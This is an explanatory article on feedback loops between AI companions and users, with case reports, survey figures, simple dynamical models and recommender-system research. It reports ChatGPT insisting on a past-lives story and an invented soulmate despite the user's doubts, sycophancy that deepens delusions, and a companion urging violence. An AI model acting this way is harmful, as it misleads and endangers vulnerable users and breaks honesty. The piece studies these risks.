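# Escalation between AI companions and the users they adapt to

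## What is a continuously personalizing companion, and what counts as escalation?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Many companions personalize continuously, meaning they keep adjusting to one person based on that person's messages, stored memories or reactions such as upvotes. The person changes too, perhaps by confiding more or coming to believe what the companion writes, and this gives the companion different material to adjust to. In a few documented cases, the person and the companion have changed each other a great deal.

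Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, lived through one such escalation in the spring of 2025. According to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), she was outlining scripts with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, when its replies began to describe it as her scribe through many past lifetimes. She thought this was crazy and repeatedly asked whether it was real, but the replies continued the story. Soon she was spending more than ten hours a day with a persona called Solara and expecting to meet a soulmate she had known in 87 earlier lives. The messages set the meeting for 27 April at a beach near Santa Barbara. Nobody came. The soulmate, a fellow writer called Aven in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, did not exist. ChatGPT apologised in its ordinary voice, then returned to Solara's. Small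 went on believing until a second promised meeting, at a Los Angeles bookstore on 24 May, also failed to happen.

Her case looks mutual because the chatbot changed its story to fit her. When she scouted the first meeting place and could not find the promised bench, the chatbot moved the meeting a mile up the road. After the failure at the beach, it said the soulmate would also be a creative partner who would help Small break into Hollywood, which was her own ambition. Small, in turn, said that the more the chatbot stressed a claim, the more it felt as though it might be true. Her case is a clear example of a delusional spiral, a conversation or series of conversations in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising. It is weaker evidence about what caused the rise, because it rests on her recollection and the transcripts she shared with reporters, and because she already believed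 in past lives.

### Who uses companions

New York state law defines "AI companion" more narrowly. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a companion simulates a sustained human-like relationship by retaining past interactions and preferences to personalize the exchange and keep it going, by asking unprompted questions about feelings, and by sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. Personalization is therefore part of the legal definition. The law excludes systems whose makers primarily design and market them for efficiency, research or technical help. Small's experience shows the difficulty with that exclusion, since she had opened ChatGPT to work on screenplays.

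Estimates of how many people use companions vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 4% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% said they used them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five said they used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). But Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 adults in May, found that 35% said they had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users.

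Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put the share of adult internet users who use AI companions at 27%, but it counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only a fifth of that group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those are roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

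Surveys of young people give higher numbers. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* cites a 2025 finding from the advocacy group Common Sense Media that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried a companion at least once and 33% had used one for social interaction or relationships. Jacqueline Nesi, who researches teenagers and technology, thinks those numbers may be slightly inflated because some teenagers may have counted any chatbot.

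Dedicated companion apps account for a small part of companion use. Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 83% had recently used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Evidence about general-purpose chatbots therefore covers most companion users, but it is less informative about products designed around a bond with the user.

### How a companion adapts to one person

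A companion can adapt to a user in four ways. Within a conversation, the model bases each reply on what both sides have already written. Across conversations, it can draw on a memory profile, which is a stored summary of facts about the user. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that since April 2025 the chatbot has drawn on all past chats as well as memories the user asked it to save, and OpenAI describes a background process called "dreaming" that automatically curates memories from those chats. Users can also set a persona themselves: 28% of the companion users in Elon's survey had given their bot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customized its personality. Lastly, a company can adjust the system based on the user's reactions. The makers of Replika, a companion app, tell customers that it learns from their votes, which they cast with buttons that include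 "Love", "Funny", "Offensive", and thumbs up and down.

These routes can reinforce one another. In its help pages, Replika advises users to upvote correct recollections to reinforce them, and promises that the app will grow more personalized the longer they use it. This is the company's own account, and how much memory changes a companion's replies would need to be measured. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that, with this kind of personalization, a user at interaction 500 is talking to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10, and that the user's own behaviour has helped to change it. Their paper is a theoretical framework adapted from developmental psychology, with no new data. It is useful here mainly because it analyses the person and the program as a pair.

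### Feedback, escalation and runaway

In a feedback loop, a change in one party alters the other, which in turn affects the first. Such a loop is not inherently dangerous. *Significant Other AI* (Park, 2026) proposes a companion deliberately designed as a closed loop. One component would predict the user's emotional swings so that the replies can calm them, and another would monitor how often, how intensely and how exclusively the person relies on the companion. The design has not been built, but it illustrates how a loop could steady a user if the companion responded to distress by reducing it.

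Escalation is the opposite case, in which some state of the user and some behaviour of the companion both rise, each partly causing the other's rise. It becomes runaway when it continues without further outside cause until a limit stops it. Growth that levels off near such a limit has reached saturation. For example, nobody can be more than completely certain, or talk to a chatbot for more than all their waking hours, and Small was close to that second limit at ten hours a day. Damping is anything that weakens the returning influence or pulls either party back towards where it started. The empty beach damped Small's belief for an evening, but the belief ended only after the bookstore as well.

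On the companion's side of the loop, the most commonly suspected cause of escalation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. In Elon's survey, 35% of companion users said their bot at times agreed with them too much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot extremely sycophantic. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* connects this episode with the fostering of delusions in some people. Small's second failed meeting came in late May, so withdrawing the update did not end her spiral.

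Sycophancy can drive escalation even when the model's tendency to agree stays constant. If a user's claim grows bolder each evening and the model endorses it each time, the endorsements grow bolder too. A model can also move gradually away from its trained default character during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. Solara looks like an example, given how abruptly ChatGPT's standard voice reappeared at the beach.

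### What can escalate

Conviction is the best documented kind of escalation. In January, Michigan Public (2026) reported on the Human Line, a support group for people whose lives chatbots have upended. It found that members' stories commonly involved hours of rambling conversation in which the chatbot continually affirmed them. One member, James, had believed he was in touch with a digital god. People join such a group because something went wrong, so their stories cannot show how often long, affirming conversations end badly.

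Users can become more attached to a companion without holding any false belief. Among the companion users in Elon's survey, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. On the companion's side, the counterpart to attachment is relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes self-disclosure, simulated emotion, signs of investment in the user and other behaviour that invites a personal bond. A single survey measures attachment at only one moment, though, so it cannot show whether attachment escalates over time.

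Time spent is easier to count. Ayrin, a woman in her twenties, created a ChatGPT persona called Leo in the summer of 2024 and spent up to 56 hours a week with it, according to Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025). In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, says that people without earlier psychological problems who get into trouble have typically used chatbots for hours on end, often neglecting human company, sleep or even food.

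Sexual, violent or emotional content can also intensify. Ayrin's conversations with Leo included erotic chats. The California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* mentions a companion that encouraged a 19-year-old to kill the Queen. Some of Elon's respondents wrote that they vent suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. An extreme message alone doesn't show escalation, which would require a sequence in which each party answers the other's last step with a larger one. Brief reports like these don't include that sequence.

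### Four patterns that resemble escalation

Ruth, an invented user, is a translator who has moved to a new city and talks every evening to a companion she calls Wren. One night she mentions that her sister has not answered a text. Wren takes Ruth's side, its memory profile records the sister as dismissive, and the next conversation opens with a question about her. Ruth searches old messages for slights and brings them to Wren, which now treats the rift as a fact, and she goes looking for more. After three months she is sure that her sister wants her out of the family, and she spends four hours an evening talking to Wren instead of half an hour. This pattern is escalation. It is also runaway if the sister has done nothing new in that time and Ruth's certainty has grown only because of the conversations.

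A researcher could test whether the loop drives the rise by keeping one party from changing. If the loop is the cause, wiping Wren's memory each night, or replacing Ruth with a simulated user (a language model or mathematical rule that stands in for a person), should slow the rise. If the story were slightly different, these steps would not slow it.

Suppose Ruth has lost most of her clients, sleeps badly and thinks the worst of everyone, and would have grown just as suspicious if she had kept a paper diary instead. Her long evenings with the companion would then be a symptom of her decline. It is very hard to rule this out with surveys. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers, quoted by Gault, could not determine whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Pierre considers troubling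 cases rare and more likely among people with existing mental-health problems. An outside cause and a loop can also work together, as when losing clients starts a decline that the conversations then prolong.

Ruth may also stay the same while Wren changes. Wren's maker releases an update, and the replies become gushing and dramatic while Ruth keeps making the same mild complaint about her sister. Anyone who read only Wren's half of the log would see a steep rise in emotional intensity. Fabes and colleagues point out that silent model updates can change how a relationship feels without the user realising that someone outside it made a decision. The makers of Replika acknowledge that a companion can seem different after an update, and advise users to keep chatting and reacting until it feels like itself again.

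In one-way persuasion, the companion influences the user but does not adapt to her. In this version, Wren's operator has written a fixed instruction to warn every user against relying on family. Ruth gradually comes to agree, but nothing she types alters the warning, and a user who argued back would get the same one. The early part of Small's story partly fits this pattern, since the chatbot kept making claims about past lives however often she questioned them. The relocated meeting and the Hollywood partner do not fit, because the chatbot adapted those details to what she had told it or hoped for.

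A relationship that deepens and then settles is the hardest pattern to distinguish from escalation, because the two parties do influence each other. Ruth and Wren develop private jokes, the memory profile fills with the names of her friends, and their evenings lengthen to an hour and stay there. The first weeks meet the definition of escalation. But each round adds less than the one before, and when the rise ends, Ruth still has most of her day and most of her doubts. Under saturation the rise also levels off, but only at the limit. Whether a pair settles or saturates depends on the loop gain, which is the share of a sustained change in one party that comes back to it through the other.

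Fabes and colleagues list relationship phases that run from novelty through calibration to either stability or rupture. Replika's help pages describe a companion that tries out topics early on and is usually well established by level 50 of the app's progress scale, though the user may not have settled by then. Ayrin's bond with Leo grew to those 56 hours a week and then faded. According to FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025), by the end of March 2025 she was barely using ChatGPT, though she still paid $200 a month for it, and she was developing feelings for one of her new friends, a man who had an AI partner of his own.

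## When does mutual influence run away instead of settling?

Fabes and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not model the conditions under which a relationship like Ayrin's or Small's stabilises, accelerates or deteriorates. A model with only two variables is enough to work out one of these conditions exactly.

Take Ruth, the invented translator, and her companion Wren. Let u be the amount by which Ruth's suspicion of her sister exceeds its ordinary level, and c the amount by which Wren's replies support that suspicion more than they usually would. From one session to the next the two numbers change as follows, with u′ and c′ for the new values:

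u′ = a·u + b·c + s

c′ = d·c + e·u

The numbers a and d measure persistence. If a is 0.9, nine-tenths of Ruth's extra suspicion remains at the next session. A longer-lasting memory gives Wren a higher d. Wren's influence on Ruth is b, and Ruth's influence on Wren is e. The term s covers anything from outside that makes Ruth more suspicious, such as another unanswered text.

Some companions contain something very like c. *ZifaMem* (2026) describes a design with a numerical mood that the user's words push up or down. The mood has inertia, a pull back to a baseline and fixed bounds. In most products, c would have to summarise many things, which may not all persist equally. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports on 19 people who used a companion over time. One found that it relied too heavily on what they had said in the onboarding session, while nine said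 that their corrections did not last or that they had given up correcting it. Such a companion has a higher d for what users say at onboarding than for their later corrections.

### The loop gain

Suppose that a and d are below one and that both influences are positive. If Ruth's suspicion rises by one unit and stays there, Wren's support climbs until the amount that fades each session, (1 − d)·c, equals the amount Ruth adds, e. It therefore levels off at e/(1 − d). By the same reasoning, one lasting unit of extra support from Wren eventually adds b/(1 − a) to Ruth's suspicion. The loop gain is the product of these two effects:

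loop gain = b·e / ((1 − a)(1 − d))

At a gain of 0.5, one unit of suspicion comes back as half a unit, that half comes back as a quarter, and the total approaches two. For any positive gain below one, the total approaches 1/(1 − gain). If the gain is above one, each return is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

The table shows how Ruth's suspicion changes, starting from zero, under a steady push of s = 1, with a = 0.9. In the last two columns, b and e are both 0.1. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a user or a product.

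| Session | Without Wren's influence | d = 0.8 (gain 0.5) | d = 0.95 (gain 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 43.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 205 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 3,419 |

With d at 0.8, the push has twice the effect it would have without Wren, but the pair still settles. Raising d alone to 0.95 makes the suspicion grow without limit. The three columns are still close together after ten sessions, so someone who watched only those sessions could hardly tell whether the suspicion would settle or keep growing.

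The cases also differ in what happens when the push stops. On her own, Ruth would lose half of her extra suspicion in about seven sessions. With a gain of 0.5, she would need about 17. With a gain of 2, her suspicion runs away in the strict sense, because it keeps growing without any push and eventually doubles every 25 sessions.

The condition for mutual influence to settle is much older than chatbots. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) restates Lewis Richardson's model of an arms race, which is stable when the product of the two countries' self-restraint exceeds the product of their mutual fear. Rinaldi (1996), in *Love Dynamics*, derived the same inequality for two lovers, with forgetting in place of restraint. Cherif and Barley (2009), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamics of Interpersonal and Romantic Relationships*,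 wrote it as a ratio that must stay below one. These models agree because they share the same algebra, so their agreement is not evidence that real companions behave this way. Rinaldi also showed that the pair takes longer to settle as this ratio approaches one, which holds for any pair that fits the equations. Slow recovery might therefore be a warning sign.

### Why a few users can run away while most settle

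The formula divides by what fades, so small differences in persistence matter most when little fades. If a user's persistence is 0.94 instead of 0.9, with d at 0.8, her gain is 0.83 and the same steady push takes her to 100 instead of 20. At 0.96 her gain is 1.25 and she escalates without settling, although she is talking to the same companion as everyone else. A user with ordinary persistence who takes the companion's replies more to heart, with b at 0.25, also has a gain of 1.25. If 95 users in a hundred have a gain of 0.5 and five have a gain of 1.25, the average is 0.54, so a company that tested its product on a user with the average gain would see her settle.

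Frequent use can push an ordinary user past the same threshold, even if the pair would settle at one chat a day. Suppose that fading depends on elapsed time, while influence depends on the number of sessions. If Ruth talks to Wren twice a day instead of once, less fades between sessions. Her persistence per session rises from 0.9 to about 0.95, Wren's rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, and the gain rises from 0.5 to about 1.8. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes this effect for single messages, where influence accumulates if new delusional messages arrive before the influence of the old ones has decayed.

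In the extreme case, memory never fades, so d equals one and any positive mutual influence, however slight, is enough for runaway. Control engineers know this problem. Eslami and Yu (2026) warn in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* that unbounded memory in an AI agent may cause drift, and the linear version of their framework assumes that memory decays by itself.

### Limits, tipping points and hysteresis

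Real suspicion does not grow to hundreds of times the size of the disturbance that started it. Rinaldi called unbounded feelings "obviously unrealistic" and recommended modeling very reactive couples with bounded reactions instead. Bounds stop the growth, and combined with a threshold they can also give the pair two stable states.

Suppose Wren's replies don't change until Ruth's suspicion passes 5 units, then respond to the excess as before, and Wren's support can't exceed 20, with d at 0.95 and the other values unchanged. With no outside push, the pair can now settle with suspicion and support either both at zero or both at 20. The tipping point between these states is where both are at 10. A pair that starts slightly below it falls to zero, and one that starts slightly above it climbs to 20.

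A steady push of 0.4 raises Ruth's suspicion to 4, and the suspicion fades when the push ends. A steady push of 0.6 raises it past 5, where Wren's replies begin to respond to it, and it eventually climbs to 26. When that push ends, it falls only to 20. This is hysteresis, in which removing the cause does not undo the change. Evidence in the sister's favour could bring the suspicion back down, but it would have to amount to a push of more than 0.5 in the opposite direction and last long enough. Shortening Wren's memory by returning d to 0.8 would also work, because the suspicion could no longer settle at the higher level and would return to zero without any evidence.

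*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) applies similar mathematics to false beliefs. In its model, the user's conviction is the logarithm of the odds they give the false view, and the chatbot responds instantly, with no memory. The feedback strength is the degree to which the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The user's tendency to return to a settled view counteracts this feedback. In the simplest version, that settled view is complete indecision, and an undecided user stays undecided as long as this tendency is stronger than the feedback. Once the feedback is stronger, indecision becomes unstable, and the user ends up either believing the claim or rejecting it.

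In their equation, a belief also becomes harder to dislodge as feedback grows. At one and a half times the threshold, a believer settles at about 84% certainty. At twice the threshold, certainty rises only to about 90%, but the contrary evidence needed to tip the believer back is almost three times as strong. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit the equation to real conversations, so these figures illustrate how a belief can become entrenched but don't estimate how many people this happens to.

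Whether a shock does lasting harm depends on both the pair and the shock. Rinaldi and Gragnani (1996), in *Love Dynamics Between Secure Individuals*, divided couples with bounded reactions into robust ones, which recover from any disturbance (such as a temporary infatuation with somebody else), and fragile ones, which a heavy disturbance can leave permanently hostile.

### Boredom, chance and other people

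The two-number model keeps its coefficients fixed, but people get bored. If b falls by 2% each session, a gain of 2 drops below one after about 35 sessions, and the state begins to fade soon afterwards unless outside influence sustains it. Ayrin's bond with Leo may have faded in this way, though she had also made new friends. If a user quits, the loop ends immediately, and how her state changes after that depends only on her own persistence.

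Coefficients can also change in ways that make escalation worse. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) summarises a model by Paul Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral.

*Teacher Knows It Best* places chatbot users in a social network and finds that ties to well-informed people subtract directly from the feedback strength. A few well-connected people who learn the truth can tip the whole group out of a false belief, although the model assumes that the group's opinion never sways them. Suppose Ruth's friends like her sister, and their influence doubles the share of her suspicion that fades between sessions, from 0.1 to 0.2. This halves the gain. If she starts spending her evenings with Wren instead of those friends, the gain goes back up.

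Chance matters most near a tipping point. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh and colleagues simulated 50 users who started almost exactly undecided and had the same temperament and chatbot. Random variation in the information they received alone led some to the false view and others to the true one. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence that the user was unusually vulnerable.

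### Companions that resist

So far Wren has mirrored Ruth. If e is negative, Wren's replies counter her suspicion instead, for example by suggesting that her sister is busy. With e at −0.1 and d at 0.8, the gain is −0.5, and the steady push of 1 takes Ruth's suspicion to 6.7, compared with 10 on her own and 20 with a mirroring companion. Longer memory now helps her, and at d = 0.95, the value that produced the runaway under mirroring, her suspicion settles at 3.3.

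This works only if Ruth still gives weight to Wren's replies when they contradict her. If contradiction makes her hold her view more strongly, b is also negative. The two negative influences then multiply to a positive gain, so an argument can run away just as flattery can.

Strong correction can also make the swings grow if it comes too late. Suppose Wren pushes back five times as hard, with e at −0.5 and d at 0.8, but responds to Ruth's state from some sessions earlier, perhaps because the memory profile updates slowly. With a lag of three sessions, her suspicion swings above and below its resting level, but the swings die out. With a lag of ten, they grow, because Wren is still defending the sister after the suspicion has gone and stops just as it returns. With gentler correction, where the gain is between −1 and zero, no lag can make the swings grow in this model, because each one comes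 back smaller.

In other models, delay can destabilise even a moderate pair. Faria and Martynyuk assume that countries react late to their own arms level as well as to their rival's, and they prove that a long enough lag destabilises a pair whose restraint exceeds its fear. They also found that an earlier analysis had put the tolerable lag three times too high. *Time Delay Effect on the Love Dynamical Model* (2011) adds lags to a model of lovers, who may put off a confession while they weigh its pros and cons.

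Some pairs neither settle nor run away. Cherif and Barley showed that when one partner responds warmly to affection and the other retreats from it, their feelings swing back and forth with shrinking force, but random disturbances can keep the swings going indefinitely. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI use might alter the mutual influence between a person's reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge, starting from equations of the same form as Ruth and Wren's. Reversing one of the two influences and weakening the damping produced a regular cycle that never ended, even without randomness. A companion's user in a similar cycle might alternate between weeks of heavy reliance and weeks of distance, and a researcher who saw only an upswing could easily mistake it for runaway.

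## What do models of recommender feedback loops predict?

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs, products or news items a person sees, and it learns from what the person does with them. Like Wren, it adapts to a user who may also be adapting to it. Researchers have studied this loop using specific recommendation algorithms, which allow more definite predictions than the two numbers for Ruth and Wren.

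A recommender system learns only from items it has chosen. It shows a few, records which ones the user clicks, and then shows more like those. If a new user's first clicks happen to be on cooking videos, the system may fill her page with cooking and collect more and more evidence that she likes it, but none about the astronomy videos she never saw.

Recommender feedback loops can narrow what people do even if their tastes never change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They compared training a recommender once with retraining it repeatedly on clicks that its own earlier recommendations had shaped. Repeated retraining made users behave more alike, and more rounds strengthened the effect, but users got no more value from what they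 chose. Those whose behaviour converged most tended to get the least value. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) cites simulations by Mansoury and colleagues (2020) for another effect of such loops, popularity bias, in which popular items receive still more exposure. Increasingly narrow clicks are therefore weak evidence that a person's interests have narrowed.

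### Interests that reinforce themselves

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) also let the user's tastes change. A number μ represents her interest in each item, and it is high if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. Her response to a recommendation depends on her current interests, and it changes both those interests and the recommender's estimates of them. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the "echo chamber", the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest, from the "filter bubble", the recommender's narrow selection.

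To isolate the user's side, they suppose the recommender serves the same item forever. At each step, the user's interest in the item, μ(t), changes by a random amount that depends on her current interest. Her interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability one, its distance from the starting value eventually exceeds any bound, even if it returns in between (limsup |μ(t) − μ(0)| = ∞). It is strongly degenerate if that distance grows to infinity without returning (lim |μ(t) − μ(0)| = ∞). For several items, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes from the starting values.

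The theorem on weak degeneracy uses F(μ, 0), the probability that an interest at level μ does not rise at the next step. It requires a threshold m such that F(μ, 0) < 1 whenever μ is at or above m, and F(μ, 0) > 0 whenever μ is at or below m, with F continuous there. An interest at or above the threshold therefore always has some chance of rising, and one at or below it always has some chance of not rising.

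Weak degeneracy is much broader than runaway, since even quite stable interests can meet these conditions. Suppose an interest loses a tenth of its distance from zero at each step and then receives a random push drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It will spend about 95% of its time within 4.5 units of zero. It is still weakly degenerate, because a large enough run of pushes will eventually carry it past any given distance from zero.

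Strong degeneracy is closer to runaway, and its theorem needs two more conditions. First, no single change may exceed some fixed size c, so |μ(t+1) − μ(t)| ≤ c. Second, for some ε > 0, the average change must be above ε for all sufficiently high interests and below −ε for all sufficiently negative ones. Strong liking then tends to grow and strong dislike tends to deepen, at an average rate that stays above ε. An interest that has moved far enough out has a better than even chance of never returning, and if it does return, it will move out again. With probability one, it eventually tends to plus or minus infinity.

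The last condition comes close to assuming the result. The proof shows what happens to people whose interests reinforce themselves in this way, but not whether anyone's interests do. Finding that out requires evidence about real users, such as the field studies of YouTube.

Ruth's suspicion would be self-reinforcing if its persistence were above one, a case the loop-gain formula excludes. If her suspicion grew by 2% every time her sister came up, it would double after 35 such conversations. This would happen even if Wren gave the same reply each time, so the loop would not be the cause. Wren could affect only the pace, by raising the subject more or less often.

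### How the recommender sets the pace

Jiang and colleagues simulated this pace for one user and a pool of 100 items, averaging the results over 30 runs. The recommender served five items per step for 5,000 steps. The user clicked an item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is her interest in it. This probability is 50% when μ is 0 and 99.3% when μ is 5. A click changed μ by δ and a pass changed it by −δ, with a random δ between −0.01 and 0.01 for each item. The researchers compared five algorithms, which the table lists from the fastest degeneration to the slowest. The last column comes from a separate test with growing pools.

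| Algorithm | Which items it serves | Pool growth that stopped degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest δ | None of the rates tested |
| Oracle | Those with the highest true interest | None of the rates tested |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates in a random draw from the plausible values | In proportion to time |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | New items first, then those with the best click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | With the square root of time, apart from a slight upward tilt |
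| Random | Any | With the square root of time |

The differences come largely from repetition. An item with a δ of 0.009 can move by up to 45 units in 5,000 steps if the recommender serves it every time. The random recommender serves each item about once every 20 steps, so the same item can move by only about 2.25 units.

In this simulation, the interest in an item runs to infinity only if δ is positive, although Jiang and colleagues state that it does so for every item. If δ is negative, a click lowers the interest and a pass raises it, which pulls the interest back towards zero. About half the items had a negative δ. But under every algorithm except Random, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items.

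A more accurate recommender speeds this up. Oracle has an exact model of the user's interests, so it serves the items she is most likely to click, and each click on a self-reinforcing item raises her interest further. A less accurate recommender sometimes serves items she doesn't click. Optimal Oracle is faster still because it picks the items for which her interest changes most per response, even if she is coming to intensely dislike some of them.

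Exploration means serving items other than the current favourites in order to learn about them. It usually slows degeneration by spreading exposure across more items, but a little exploration can speed it up. Oracle can keep serving items that began with high interest and never try one that started lower but has a larger δ. When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to Oracle's scores, it found such items by chance and degeneration sped up. Larger errors slowed it down. In a fixed pool, even Random only delays degeneration, because it keeps returning to the same items.

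A larger pool also slows the feedback loop for algorithms that explore. With 10,000 items and five servings per step, UCB needs 2,000 steps to try each item once. But a larger pool speeds up the loop for both oracles, because it contains more extreme items.

A pool that keeps growing can prevent degeneration altogether, because the recommender can limit how often it serves each item. To serve five items per step without serving any item more than ten times, it needs at least one new item every two steps. New items don't help if the algorithm doesn't serve them, and both oracles degenerated at every growth rate. Jiang and colleagues recommend combining steady growth with continuous random exploration.

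Past a certain point, nobody could observe the speeds at which interests change in the simulations. A user whose interest is 5 already clicks almost every time, so her behaviour would hardly change if her interest rose to 45. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden and that any practical study would need a good proxy for them.

### Preference amplification and a test at Facebook

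Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, 2021) criticised this model for leaving out how a recommender chooses items and for treating items as unrelated to each other. They modelled matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and each item by a list of features. The system multiplies the two lists feature by feature and adds up the results to get a score s, then predicts that the user will like the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It selects items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen.

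Their central assumption is that the user drifts slightly beyond the prediction. Her true probability of liking an item differs from the predicted one by

γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is her sensitivity, and α is how far the prediction is from certainty. For example, at a score of 0.7 the system predicts a 67% chance that she will like the item. If γ is 0.5, the true chance is 83%. The system therefore receives more likes than it predicted and raises the score, and her true chance of liking the item again exceeds the prediction. At a negative score, the score and her liking both move towards dislike.

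Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process has only one balance point, a user with no preferences at all, provided that the items vary along every feature. For any other user, even one with only slight initial preferences, the system's preference scores grow larger overall at every step. If the features are also uncorrelated across items, each nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign.

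They left open how fast this growth is, but their drift function implies that it soon becomes tiny. For a single item with one feature of value 1, a γ of 0.5 and the learning rate of 1 that they used in most simulations, a score of 2 rises by 0.005 per step. A score of 3, where the predicted chance of liking is 95%, rises by only 0.00002. The score never stops growing, but in practice the predicted chance of liking levels off near certainty.

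In Kalimeris and colleagues' model, a user's preferences would stop changing if the recommender stopped updating, because her liking depends only on the current score, whereas in Jiang's model they would keep changing. The feedback loop therefore causes the escalation in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, but only because they built it so that a user cannot hold a preference the system has misjudged. The escalation depends just as much on the direction of the drift. If people grew slightly tired of what they liked, the same equations would shrink every score, as long as the system updated in small enough steps. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people do tire quickly of very similar recommendations.

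Kalimeris and colleagues also ran simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real film and song ratings. More sensitive users escalated faster. In one test, a small share of the items stood for problematic content, and the simulated users leaned towards it from the start. Cutting that share from 1% to 0.1% did not stop the system from recommending those items increasingly often. The system reached them through ordinary items that resembled them. Making the system respond less strongly to feedback, especially as time went on, kept its recommendations more varied.

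The researchers then tried a simpler remedy on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users whose viewing over a week had averaged more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and left a control group of the same size alone. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively fewer of these videos than the control group, and their overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. The team called the results highly encouraging in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021).

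The experiment is good evidence that a platform can reduce one kind of repetitive content without losing engagement, at least for three weeks. It is much weaker evidence for amplification, because lower scores would reduce exposure whether or not a feedback loop existed, and the experiment did not measure whether users' preferences changed. The extra interactions might only mean that the treated users had been seeing more of these videos than they wanted.

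### Users who resist or have limits

Escalation can stop well short of the extreme if the user's original opinion continues to influence her. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a reader whose opinion on one issue lies between −1 and 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her current one and the position of the latest article, which is always −1 or 1. She is more likely to click on articles that agree with her. The recommender usually shows her articles from the side with the higher click rate so far.

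In the main example, the original opinion has a weight of 15%, the current opinion 70% and the article 15%, and the recommender serves its less favoured side 5% of the time. According to the formulas, a reader who starts at 0.30 ends up at 0.60 on average if the recommender favours her side, and at −0.30 if a few early clicks lead it to favour the other side. With articles chosen at random, she would average 0.15. Personalization makes her view more extreme or even reverses it, but her opinion then fluctuates around a fixed level because the recommender already serves the same side almost always and her original opinion still limits its influence. If her original opinion had no weight, she would average 0.90 or −0.90.

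More randomness reduces this distortion but also reduces clicks. If the recommender served the less favoured side 25% of the time instead of 5%, the reader who reached 0.60 would reach only 0.40, and the click rate would fall from 77% to 60%. A company that earns money from clicks would therefore have a reason to keep the randomness low.

Limits alone do not provide such an anchor. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a preference is an arrow of fixed length that can turn but not grow. It turns towards a recommended item the user likes and away from one she dislikes, and it turns further when her reaction is stronger. If the recommender keeps serving one item she likes even slightly, her preference eventually points straight at it. With a step size of 0.1, her affinity for the item rises from 0.1 to above 0.9 after 32 recommendations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

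A recommender can therefore score well without learning what the user originally wanted, simply by repeating something she mildly likes. Dean and Morgenstern show that this can lead to "mode collapse", in which people with similar tastes converge on the same item and lose the differences between them.

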